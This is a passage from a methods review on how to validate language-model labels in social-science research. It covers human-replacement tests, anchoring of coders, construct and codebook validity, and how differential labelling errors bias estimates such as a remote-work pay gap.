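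Cheng and colleagues estimated J for the best model on each of six tasks and found it within 0.01 of zero on four of them. But they counted a label as correct whenever all three experts gave it, so their estimate misses any mistake that the model shares with all three.

### Testing whether a model can replace a coder

Individual coders don't match the majority label perfectly, so a model's score against that label is hard to judge on its own. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with each coder in turn. The test needs at least three coders, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

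Suppose three people, A, B and C, each code the same 100 posts. The researcher sets A aside and checks, for each post, whether A or the model agrees with more of the remaining coders. A and the model give the same label on 86 posts. On two more posts they differ, and B agrees with one of them while C agrees with the other. These 88 posts are ties. Of the remaining 12, the model matches both B and C on four, and A matches both on eight. The model is therefore at least as close to the other coders as A on 92% of posts, and A is at least as close as the model on 96%.

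Human labels cost more than the model's, so the researcher subtracts an allowance from A's figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. If A is a trained student, A's figure drops from 96% to 81%, and the researcher uses a paired t-test to check whether the model's 92% beats it by more than chance would explain. The researcher then repeats the comparison for B and C, with a correction to limit the false wins that come from running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half the coders.

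If B and C give the same counts as A, this model passes with an allowance of 0.15. With 0.1 it fails, because a six-point margin on 100 posts isn't statistically significant after the correction. In both cases, only A matched the other coders twice as often as only the model did. A pass therefore means the model is close enough to justify the saving, and the researcher has to defend the allowance. The four models that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05. Giving experts the largest allowance makes economic sense, but it makes the test most lenient where the human labels are likely to be best.

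On nine of their ten datasets, at least one model of GPT-4o's generation passed with some form of prompting. Newer models also fail on some datasets. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for datasets in which different people code different items. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and compare alpha before and after. A model passes if they can show that disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, rises by less than a tenth. They tested 18 models, from small downloadable ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, or 95 when each could use whichever prompt worked best. The higher figure is somewhat generous because each model had several chances to pass.

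Results varied greatly by dataset. All 11 text models passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but on the Loneliness dataset, replacing one of the three human labels with a model's lowered alpha from 0.90 among the human labels to 0.61 at best.

There is some evidence that more accurate models are more likely to pass the test. On a set of images with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Where no such labels exist, the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the human coders. In simulations, even a model that labelled at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

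A model can also pass when compared with all the coders together but still disagree with some of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of coders. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx coders.

### What matching a human coder establishes

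Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders, because they show similar levels of agreement and have trouble with the same texts. This is good evidence that a capable model is no worse than one more untrained coder with the same codebook.

Two features of the study could have favoured the models, but the paper's checks make both less worrying. GPT-5.5 helped to draft the codebooks and was also one of the models tested, but the main findings held in three further replications that used the original authors' more detailed codebooks. The three human coders might also have been unusually poor, so Nakamura and colleagues compared the coders' labels with the original labels for three studies and with subject specialists' labels for parts of two others. They found no systematic sign that the coders disagreed with these labels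 more than with each other's.

A model that agrees with human coders as often as they agree with each other may still differ from them in accuracy or in the effect of its errors. Suppose each coder mislabels a random 10% of posts, so that any two of them agree on 82%. A model that also mislabels 10% will agree with each coder on about 82%, whichever posts it gets wrong. If all its errors are on sarcastic posts written after the congestion charge began, its agreement rate will match a coder's, but its errors will distort the comparison between periods. Ambiguous posts carry a similar risk, because people may disagree about them while a model consistently gives them the same label.

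### Coders who have seen the model's label

These comparisons depend on coders choosing their labels independently of the model. Many projects instead show coders the model's label and ask them to correct it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how GPT-4's suggestions affected the themes that 410 online workers assigned to excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five workers coded each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions in New York, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Among workers who saw no suggestions, 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked reached three votes. Among workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions, 81% to 87% did, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions.

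When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the unassisted labels, its average F1 was 0.47. Against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text, it was 0.79, although GPT-4's labels hadn't changed. The substantive results also changed, with "basing decisions on data" going from the rarest personal motivation for vaccination, with four mentions, to joint second, with 19.

Workers who saw the model's suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster. They failed comprehension checks about as often as the others, so inattention doesn't seem to explain the shift in their labels. The suggestions may have helped some of them notice themes they would otherwise have missed. The assisted labels could therefore be useful as data, but researchers can't use them to validate the model that suggested them. A second model is also a poor substitute for independent people. GPT-4 and Llama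 3.1 agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either did with the unassisted workers.

Model suggestions influence expert annotators too. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found that experts' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. But in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggestions still corrected many of the model's errors, and they were more accurate and agreed more with one another. For a validation sample, the safest procedure is to have people finish coding before they see any model labels.

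Online workers can also lose their independence as coders by passing the task to a chatbot without the researcher knowing. If 30% of workers return labels from the model under test and the rest agree with it 80% of the time, measured agreement will be 86%. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their crowd survey and added bot detection and other quality checks. The workers' low agreement with the three coders suggests that few workers were relying on a capable model.

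## Whether a label measures the intended concept

A model's labels may agree with those of coders who worked independently and still measure the wrong concept. For example, a survey might ask residents to describe their neighbourhood in their own words, and a model might label each answer "feels unsafe" or "does not feel unsafe". If the model labelled every complaint "feels unsafe", it would still agree with the coders on most answers, because people who feel unsafe usually complain and contented people usually don't.

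Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept the researcher intends, such as perceived neighbourhood safety. No single check establishes it. *Validating LLMs in social science*, the audit by Desai, Card and Jacobs, distinguishes six kinds of evidence and illustrates them with the same example.

Face validity means that the labels look plausible. If the model marks 90% of residents in a quiet suburb as feeling unsafe, the labels fail this quick check, but it catches only gross errors. Content validity means that the labels cover the whole concept. The researcher has to decide whether safety includes only crime or also traffic and missing pavements, and then check the labels for each part.

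Convergent validity means that the labels match an accepted measurement of the same concept, usually human coders' labels for a representative sample. Discriminant validity means that the labels don't capture a related concept instead. If the label is for respondents who feel unsafe in their neighbourhood, the researcher checks this with answers that criticise the neighbourhood for other reasons. For example, "It's filthy and the rents are absurd, but I'd walk home at 3 a.m." should not be labelled as feeling unsafe.

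Predictive validity means the labels correlate with something outside the text they should be related to, such as working street lamps. Hypothesis validity means the labels fit established theory, for example that people feel safer where neighbours know and trust each other. Neither test is decisive. Unlit streets probably attract more complaints about litter too, so a model that marked every complaint could pass the street-lamp check. And if the study asks whether trust between neighbours makes people feel safer, the researcher can't also use that relationship to validate the labels.

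Agreement with human coders is evidence only of convergent validity, because the coders and the model can make the same mistake. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human raters' scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts. Exchanging contact details is an imperfect sign of attraction, but without it the researchers would have had no hint of the shared mistake.

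### What published studies check

Desai, Card and Jacobs searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 tasks. The model labelled or scored data in 47 of the tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three.

In 29 tasks, only a word or short phrase named the concept. One prompt asked whether a post was "offensive" without defining the term. Another seven tasks used a dictionary-style definition, and only four used a detailed one that specified what to include and exclude.

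Eight tasks had no reported validation, and five of those produced data for their paper's main study. One paper used a model to label headlines for four concepts but validated only the concept most central to its research question. In 28 of the 42 tasks with some validation, researchers checked only one aspect of validity. That aspect was nearly always convergent validity, which they checked in 39 tasks overall.

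Many of these comparisons were weak even as evidence of convergent validity. One reference sample held 50 of 68,000 posts, so a category that made up 4% of the posts would have had about two examples. In eight tasks, the reference labels came from an off-the-shelf program such as LIWC, which counts words from set lists. In six of those tasks, the researchers hadn't checked how well the program worked for their task.

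The audit can count only the checks that papers reported, and some researchers may have done more. It may also count weak checks as validation. Its example of predictive validity from the published papers compares a model's simulated survey answers with the same model's explanations of them. That tests only whether the model is consistent with itself, so it is much weaker evidence than street lamps would be.

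### What the codebook leaves open

Definitions of protest differ on the minimum number of participants and on whether to count strikes, online protests and rallies in support of a person. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks that political scientists and computer scientists have used to code protests. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence, requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes and online protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes online protests. A third codebook, ACE, includes strikes. The correct label for a news story about a strike therefore depends on which definition the researcher chooses.

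Halterman and Keith argue that language models make it easy for researchers to skip deciding what a concept includes. Human coders in a pilot round ask whether strikes count as protests, which forces the researcher to decide. A model given only the word "protest" returns a plausible label for every story, so the researcher can proceed without deciding.

A more accurate model doesn't make up for an incomplete codebook. Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how peaceful protests affect an outcome, in which peaceful protests slightly raised the outcome and violent ones strongly lowered it. When the codebook didn't address violence, the estimated effect was wrong even though the simulated human coders applied the codebook perfectly. Reducing the model's errors only made the wrong estimate more precise. A statistical correction based on 1,000 human labels didn't remove the bias either, because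 those labels came from the same codebook. The simulations were designed to show this, but the same reasoning applies to any study whose reference labels come from an incomplete codebook.

### Whether the model follows the definition

A complete codebook helps only if the model's labels depend on it. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith proposed seven tests of whether they do. Four of the tests need no human labels. They check whether the model returns only permitted labels, correctly labels the codebook's own definitions and examples, and gives the same answers when the categories appear in a different order.

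The other three tests need human-labelled texts. One adds an arbitrary rule to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds a remark about supporting elephants to the document. The model has to respond correctly to all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document, rejecting the category only when both additions are present. Another test replaces informative category names such as "riot" with labels such as "LABEL_1". The last keeps the names but attaches each to a different category's definition.

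On the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did well at returning permitted labels and recognising definitions, but poorly on the elephant test. Their F1 also fell when the category names were swapped or replaced with generic ones, so their labels depended partly on what the names ordinarily mean.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap of definitions between labels on all three of Halterman and Keith's codebooks. If the definition of a rally appears under "march", a model that follows the codebook should label a rally "march". Across ten such rearrangements of the US protest codebook, Mistral-7B followed the moved definition for 10.8% of documents and gave the original label for 55.8%. Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times larger, did somewhat better in a smaller test, following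 the moved definition for 24.5% of documents and giving the original label for 57%. On party manifestos, it never followed the moved definition.

Mishra and colleagues also trained two small models further on human-labelled examples, which raised both models' accuracy under the original codebook on all three datasets. But it reliably increased adherence to moved definitions in only one of the six model-dataset pairs, by two percentage points. Someone looking only at accuracy could have mistaken the models' improvement at reproducing the old labels for a better grasp of the codebook.

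Swapping definitions is a harsh test because even a human coder would suspect a misprint if the codebook defined "riot" as a drone strike. A model that keeps the ordinary meaning in that test might still follow a narrower definition of riot. The elephant rule is more like a real exclusion, but the small models did poorly on it too. These studies didn't test the much stronger models available in late 2026, so a researcher using one would have to rerun the tests.

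Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested a more realistic change. Nine models labeled texts from toxic-language datasets that each had their own definition, and sometimes the models were given a definition from elsewhere instead. Narrow definitions of hate speech led the models to mark too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad definitions of toxicity led them to mark too many, by 9 to 13. The models therefore responded to the definitions, but their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had, so a researcher couldn't have used that confidence to spot a wrong definition.

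Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Across 54 pairs of model and dataset, models with more similar explanations tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors models made when given just the concept's name. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the datasets' labels, which a better prompt shouldn't reproduce.

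Adding short definitions to a prompt can lower agreement with human labels, but a full codebook often raises it. When Halterman and Keith gave Mistral-7B only the category names from the Pakistan codebook, its F1 was 0.29, and adding one-sentence definitions lowered it to 0.20. Desai, Card and Jacobs cite this work as evidence that detailed definitions can reduce performance, but the model scored 0.53 with the full codebook, which includes clarifications and examples. In Mishra and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.3 70B, the codebook raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.70 on the Pakistan data and lowered it from 0.66 to 0.65 on US protests. Nakamura and colleagues also found that clear rules generally improved agreement. A researcher should therefore try the full codebook before deciding to leave definitions out.

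Agreement with reference labels can drop without the measurement getting worse, because the labels can reflect unwritten conventions, as *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. In Casanova and colleagues' tests, the correct definitions gave an average accuracy of 82.0%, while using one dataset's definition of hate speech in their place gave 82.6%. A researcher who chose the prompt by accuracy alone would have picked a definition of the wrong concept.

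Worked examples in the prompt can also override a revised definition. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of "protest" and "rally" but left the old labels on the examples, and Llama 3.3 70B's F1 under the new definitions was 0.28. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to 0.60. Researchers who revise a codebook midway through a project therefore need to relabel the examples too.

### Whether a correct label is enough

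A researcher who only wants to count the residents who feel unsafe doesn't need to know how the model arrived at its labels, as long as the labels are correct. The same is true for a regression, since both use only the labels. If people code a random sample of the same collection using a sound definition, and find few errors with no pattern to them, the researcher can use the labels.

Pita accepts that surface cues are enough for some concepts. Whether a text is positive or negative depends largely on its evaluative words, so a model that relies on those words measures the intended concept. In contrast, according to theory, a text expresses the moral concept of care only if it presents a being as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance on it. A clinical report of an injury uses the vocabulary of suffering but takes no moral stance, so a model that relied on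 vocabulary would mislabel it as care.

Such a shortcut causes errors when only one of the cue and the concept is present, which may be rare in one population and common in another. For example, a model might label every complaint as "feels unsafe". In one city, 300 of 1,000 residents complain, 270 of them because they feel unsafe. The labels are 97% accurate, and the model's estimate of 30% is close to the true 27%. In another city, where rents have just risen, 300 of 1,000 residents also complain, but only 150 feel unsafe. The model's estimate is again 30%, twice the true share. A researcher who had validated the labels only in the first city would conclude that residents felt equally unsafe in both.

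Pita cites an experiment on older language models trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The models had learned to predict "yes" when the sentences shared most of their words. On test cases where this cue gave the wrong answer, they were right less than 10% of the time, far worse than guessing.

Pita also describes a study in which four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. The best model's errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics on ten of 19 codes, compared with only one for a classifier trained on human codes from the same project. The study shows that a model's accuracy can differ between populations, but it doesn't establish that shortcuts caused the errors.

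Borderline items can cause the same problem within one population. If 2% of news stories are about strikes, a model that labels them as protests, although the codebook excludes them, can still be 98% accurate. If strikes then rise to 10% of stories in a recession while protests stay at 10%, the share of stories the model labels as protests rises from 12% to 20%, and the researcher reports an increase in protest that didn't happen. A random validation sample from before the recession would contain few strike stories, so the researcher would need to add some deliberately.

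Pita's remedy, grain calibration, splits the concept into yes-or-no questions, requires a quoted passage for each answer, and combines the answers by an explicit rule. For neighbourhood safety, the questions might be whether the resident mentions a possible harm, whether it concerns the neighbourhood, and whether the resident feels at risk. The researcher fits the rule to human codes and checks whether each question's weight matches the theory.

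This would make some shortcuts visible, but Pita offers an argument and a procedure but no new experiment. The model could also use a shortcut to answer each of the smaller questions, and a quoted passage doesn't prove that the model's answer depended on it. A more direct check is to have people code answers in which the suspected cue points to the wrong label. In the first city, those are the 30 complaints from residents who felt safe, and the model mislabeled all of them.

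## How labelling errors distort findings

Even with a sound codebook and a model that follows it, some labels will be wrong. The harm to a finding depends on how many errors there are and how they are distributed across the groups a study compares. If errors are equally common in each group, a real difference looks smaller than it is. If they are more common in one group, the study can report a difference that doesn't exist or get the direction of a real one wrong.

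### Equal error rates shrink a difference

Suppose 30% of party A's speeches and 20% of party B's attack an opponent, and a model labels both parties' speeches with a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The share it marks as attacks is the attacks it finds plus its false positives:

Party A: 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 32.5%

Party B: 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 25%

The true gap of 10 percentage points has shrunk to 7.5. Party A has 10 points more attacks, and the model finds 85% of them, which adds 8.5 points to its count. But party A also has 10 points fewer harmless speeches, so it collects one point fewer false positives. Subtracting one line from the other gives the general rule:

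observed gap = (recall + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier, called Youden's J, is 0.75 here. It would be 1 if the labels were perfect and 0 if they were unrelated to the truth. The researcher also needs about twice as many speeches to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should choose model graders by this multiplier, because they mainly use graders to compare how often different chatbots misbehave. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 answers violate a policy. Grader B has higher accuracy than grader A (90% against 85%) and a higher F1. But A's multiplier is 0.61 and B's is 0.49, so A preserves more of any difference between chatbots. A also produces nearly twice as many false positives, which add noise, so at this violation rate the two graders would detect a small difference about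 equally well, despite B's higher accuracy.

The multiplier is different when the label is the explanatory variable. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether posts opposing a congestion charge get more likes, and they actually get 10 more on average. In the two-by-two table for that example, 33% of the posts marked "opposes" don't oppose the charge, and 5% of the other posts do. Each group mixes posts that oppose the charge with posts that don't, so if the errors are unrelated to likes, the observed gap is 10 × (1 − 0.33 − 0.05), or about 6 likes. If only 2% of posts oppose the charge, precision drops to 14% and the observed gap falls to 1.4 likes.

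Labelling errors can inflate an effect as well as shrink it, so a statistically significant result isn't necessarily safe. Many researchers believe that errors can only shrink an effect, which TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call a misconception in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. Random errors can only shrink the effect in a simple linear regression with one predictor, but they can inflate it when there are several. For example, a study that controls for a post's toxicity using noisy labels removes only part of toxicity's influence, and the rest can be wrongly attributed to another variable. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. They found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

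### Unequal error rates create a difference

Suppose both parties attack an opponent in 20% of their speeches. The model's recall is 0.85 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for party A and 0.95 for party B, perhaps because party A uses heated language that the model mislabels as attacks.

Party A: 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 25%

Party B: 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 21%

The labels are about 91% accurate overall, yet the researcher finds a four-point gap between the parties where none exists. With 10,000 speeches from each party, the gap is about 6.7 times its standard error, far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

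This is differential error, and its effect depends on how common the category is. The five-point difference in specificity applies to the 80% of speeches that contain no attack, so it creates a four-point gap. A five-point difference in recall would apply only to the other 20% and create a one-point gap. For rare categories, a small difference in specificity can distort a comparison more than a large difference in recall.

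Collecting more speeches makes this worse:

| Speeches per party | Typical 95% interval for the gap (points) | Chance that the interval includes the true gap of zero |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | −7.7 to 15.7 | 90% |
| **1,000** | 0.3 to 7.7 | 43% |
| **10,000** | 2.8 to 5.2 | practically none |

The interval accounts only for sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from looking at some speeches and not others. Adding speeches reduces that uncertainty but doesn't change how often the model mislabels heated language as an attack, so the interval narrows around four points instead of zero. This problem is most serious in very large collections, which language models make cheap to label.

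Pooling the parties would hide the difference in specificity, and even with the parties separated, an ordinary validation sample might be too small to reveal it. If people code 500 speeches, half from each party, about 200 speeches per party will contain no attack. The standard error of the difference in specificity is then about 2.6 points, so a true difference of five points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

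In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time. They show that uncorrected labels can safely be used as the outcome variable only if their errors average zero at every value of the explanatory variables. Equal error rates do not guarantee this. In the first example about speeches, the error rates were equal, but the model overstated party A's share by 2.5 points and party B's by 5.

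Egami and Shin (2026) point out in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that taking a majority vote among several models may reduce the number of errors without making the remaining ones harmless. If every model mistakes party A's heated language for attacks, the majority label will be wrong too.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug study to show that a less accurate labeller can distort a finding less than a more accurate one. The labels recorded whether each of 10,000 patients' notes mentioned a side effect, and the drug's true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. A labeller that made random errors on 15% of records gave an estimate of 0.62. Another labeller was 93.6% accurate, but it missed 25% of the side effects among patients who took the drug and only 1% among the others. It gave an estimate of 0.37, which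 makes the drug look much safer than it is. A third labeller was equally accurate but missed side effects mainly among patients who hadn't taken the drug, and it gave an estimate of 1.43.

Yang and Wang invented those error rates, but they also reanalysed a real trial of a literacy programme involving 5,494 young pupils. Human graders' essay scores had given an effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the essays instead, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. A researcher who chose the model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, would have found a fairly modest effect. The largest estimate, which was the closest to the original, came from a model with a correlation of 0.65. The human scores may contain errors too, so 0.44 isn't necessarily right.

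Scores on a numerical scale behave in the same way. Fang and colleagues explain that if a model scores everything one point too high, the relationship between variables doesn't change. In contrast, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which the model scores one political group slightly too high and the other slightly too low. If the errors are half a point in each direction, the average error is zero, but the gap between the groups is wrong by a full point.

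### Where differential error comes from

The variable being studied can influence the labels. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested this in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, using 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Four models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral, once without a party name and once with each of four party names. Naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the far-right Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9. The same statement would therefore be about 30 points more likely to be labelled positive when attributed to the Greens than when attributed to the Freedom Party.

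In the original experiment, only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party detectably influenced human coders. The models also reacted to the names of the two centrist parties. Some use of the name may be reasonable, since a promise of "objective" immigration policy can mean different things from different parties. But a researcher who used these labels to compare the parties' rhetoric would be measuring their reputations as well as their words. The models tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3) are now old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. Researchers can check this by swapping the party names in the same way.

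TeBlunthuis and colleagues found differential error in Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier that many researchers use. They compared its labels with human labels for 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly mark a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression that used the human labels, the number of likes had no detectable direct relationship with toxicity. Replacing the human labels with Perspective's for the same comments produced a small negative relationship.

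When the items are other models' answers, the grader's error rates can depend on which model wrote them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The grader's recall plus specificity minus one was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores for grader error widened the false gap to 33 points, because the correction used the same error rates for both.

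Differential error isn't inevitable. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model disagreed more with human coders from some demographic groups than from others, and found no reliable difference in two of three datasets. The largest gap was in the third, where the model disagreed with 38% of Black coders' labels and 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. These tests compared groups of coders, not groups of texts, so they don't show that errors would be equal across, say, two parties' speeches.

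### Missed remote jobs and the pay gap

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) traced how one model's errors changed a finding about pay. A small, 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 read the titles and descriptions of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings from 2023–24 that gave a salary, and labelled each job as fully remote or not. Farahat could check every label because employers had also filled in a field saying whether the job was remote. The model missed 2,637 of the 4,787 jobs that employers had marked as remote, or 55%. It wrongly labelled as remote only about 300 of the remaining 30,800 or so.

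Farahat then estimated the pay gap between remote jobs and other jobs similar in industry, experience level and type of work. With the model's labels, remote jobs paid 0.086 log points more, or about 9%. After a correction based on a close reading of 650 postings, the gap was about 0.14 log points, or 15%, so the original estimate was nearly 40% too low.

The model tended to catch short postings that announced remote work near the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Longer postings were usually for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. Each miss distorted both groups by moving a well-paid job from the remote group to the comparison group.

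To separate the two kinds of error, Farahat treated the employers' field as correct and repaired the model's labels in different ways:

| Labels used | Estimated pay gap (log points) |
|---|---|
| **Employers' field** | 0.150 |
| **Model's labels** | 0.086 |
| **Model's labels without the false positives** | 0.077 |
| **Model's labels without the misses** | 0.153 |
| **Same number of misses, chosen at random** | 0.128 |

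Removing the false positives didn't reduce the bias, but removing the misses eliminated it. About two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and one third from how many it missed.

By missing remote jobs, the labels also changed how much each group's pay gap counted in the regression's estimate. The gap was larger in industries where remote work was rare, so the overall estimate depends on how jobs are weighted. A regression of this kind gives most weight to the smaller group, which here was the remote jobs. The labels made remote jobs look about half as common as they were, which raised the weight on their pay gap from 0.81 to 0.92. This change in weight accounted for roughly a fifth of the bias.

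These labels would have passed the usual check of precision, which is to read a sample of the postings that the model marked as remote. About 95% of those postings were remote according to their text. Measured against the employers' field, precision was 88%, but most of the apparent false positives were remote jobs whose employers hadn't ticked the box. The missed jobs could not appear in such a sample, because the model hadn't marked them as remote. Finding them requires reading postings labelled "not remote", most of which are labelled correctly. A random sample of 250 postings from the whole collection would contain only about 18 misses.

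Misses don't always matter most. Farahat considered a case in which 3% of jobs are remote and the model misses half of them. If the model's errors are random, misses must outnumber false positives by about 33 to one to do as much harm. If the missed jobs pay more than the caught ones by half the true pay gap, a ratio of 1.4 to one is enough. A researcher has to read some of the unmarked items to tell which situation applies.

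The remote-pay result warrants caution, partly because it comes from one dataset and one small model. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did the first-pass reading of the 650 postings, though Farahat also read them and made or reconciled every decision. The two agreed only 67% to 73% of the time before reconciliation. The corrected estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.19 that includes the uncorrected 0.086. The interval depends slightly on how Farahat treated postings with no information about remote work. The employers' field is stronger evidence because it covers every posting and gives 0.150 without any reading by Claude.

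A more capable model given the same text would also have missed many remote jobs, because the text often didn't identify them as remote. Only about 27% of the missed postings stated in their text that the job was remote, and 51% gave no information about where the employee would work. More than half of all remote postings listed their location only as "United States", in a field the model didn't receive. Labelling those postings as remote raised recall from 45% to 72% and the estimated gap to 0.124.

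Human readers can introduce differential error too. Farahat first read 200 of the postings with the salary visible and later reread them with it hidden. The relationship between remote labels and pay was about three times as steep in the first reading as in the second. The size of this difference is very uncertain with 200 postings, but the result is a good reason to hide the outcome from anyone who codes a validation sample.

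### Socially sensitive labels

In surveys, social-desirability bias is people's tendency to give acceptable answers instead of true ones. Language models might show something similar, since developers train them to be polite and avoid harm. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for this in three models with 7 billion parameters each, using six sets of 280 to 860 tweets. In the hate-speech set, 43% of the tweets were hateful according to the reference labels:

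| | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets marked hateful | Estimated share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr** | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| **Mistral** | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| **Qwen2.5** | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's estimate is exactly right only because its misses and false positives cancel out at this share of hateful tweets. In a community where 10% of tweets were hateful, the same error rates would give an estimate of 28%. A true difference of 10 points between two communities would appear as about 4.5 points. A researcher who checked only the overall share would have missed both problems.

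Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly labelled only 3.1% of the others as offensive. A researcher using it to study abuse would greatly underestimate how much there was.

All three models understated opposition in tweets about abortion. The reference labels classed 67.5% of the tweets as "against", but Zephyr labelled only 27.9% that way, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9%, which made a majority position look like a minority one. Many of the missing tweets were labelled "none". Kotte tried four prompts, including one that stressed safety and another that asked for reasoning first, but the best result for any model was still 13.6 points too low.

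The errors are large, but the evidence that social desirability caused them is weak. Mistral marked too many tweets as hateful but missed 31% of the offensive ones, so a general tendency to avoid or overuse harmful labels doesn't explain its results. "None" is also the natural label for a tweet whose stance is unclear, so the abortion results could reflect uncertainty rather than social desirability. The three models differ in design, data and training, and Kotte doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. Only one dataset, the 280 tweets about abortion, covered political stance, and larger models may behave differently.

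Researchers can detect errors of this size without knowing their cause. Kotte suggests that 50 to 100 human-labelled items can be sufficient if they are selected to include enough of each class. In a sample of 50 offensive tweets, for example, Zephyr would miss about 36 on average.

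## How far results depend on the prompt and the model

The labels in the remote-pay study came from one model and one prompt. A researcher who chose another model or worded the question differently would have got different labels and perhaps a different pay gap. Most papers report only one of the many configurations the researchers could have defended, so readers rarely learn how much the choice affects the result.

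### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and different models

Labels can change even if the configuration stays the same. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. For a borderline post about the congestion charge, it might give "opposes" 51% and "does not oppose" 49%. At most temperature settings, the software draws at random from those probabilities, so the label can differ between runs. At temperature zero, it takes the likelier answer, however small the difference. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. Output can still vary at temperature zero. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure alone caused accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to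 nine percentage points.

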